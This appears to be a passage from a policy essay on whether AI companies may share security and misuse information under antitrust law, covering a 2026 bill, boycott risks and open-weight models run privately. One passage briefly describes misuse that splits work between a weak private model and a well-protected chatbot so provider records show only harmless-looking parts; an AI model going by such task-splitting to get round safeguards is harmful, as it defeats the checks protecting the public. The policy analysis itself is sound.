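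Meserole has asked for clear guidance on what security information companies may share under antitrust and export law. Competition agencies can review a plan in advance, but Schnabel and Crane say this often takes months. A safe harbour, which protects companies from liability if they meet set conditions, would be quicker. A 2015 law already provides one for sharing information about cyber threats, but political objections have held up its long-term renewal, according to ArcaMax.

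Senators and representatives from both parties proposed another in July 2026. The Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026) says companies could share information about threats such as adversaries stealing or distilling American models. Companies would have to notify the Justice Department in writing before any coordinated action and prove that they qualified for protection, and boycotts would stay illegal.

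It isn't clear whether a shared list of bans would count as permitted cooperation or an illegal boycott under this bill. Companies would be safer if they shared evidence and each decided alone what to do, which would also limit the spread of mistaken bans. Because the bill focuses on adversaries, it might not cover information about an ordinary domestic fraudster.

Some AI companies want a much broader antitrust exemption that would let them agree to limit AI development. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted their sincerity in September, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked contributors to its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether agreements to slow new capabilities need special protection. Such agreements would restrict competition far more than warnings about attackers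 do, so lawmakers could permit the warnings without deciding whether to permit the agreements.

A sharing scheme could also strengthen the companies that run it. If members get better warnings than outsiders, customers may reasonably consider the outsiders less safe. Opening the scheme to smaller companies would reduce this advantage, but each new member would add to the risk that sensitive information leaks.

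### Models on private computers

All these measures depend on a company receiving the user's requests, so they don't cover someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer. A cloud company that hosts open-weight models could join a sharing scheme, but a person with suitable hardware doesn't need a cloud company.

This also makes sharing less effective when someone combines a weak private model with a well-protected chatbot, as in the misuse that Jones and colleagues studied. Even if every provider pooled all its records, they would contain only the harmless-looking part of the work.

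Stricter checks may push more people towards private models. When ChatGPT began asking some users for identity documents in June, Wallstreetcn quoted one response that people might as well switch to local models immediately. Many of those who switch will do so simply because they value their privacy.

Providers can influence private models only indirectly, mainly by making their own models harder to copy. Meserole warned that when a developer openly releases a model distilled without permission, anyone can use its abilities without worrying about safeguards. Providers could delay such releases by cooperating against distillation, but that can't affect models that people have already downloaded or that developers train without copying.
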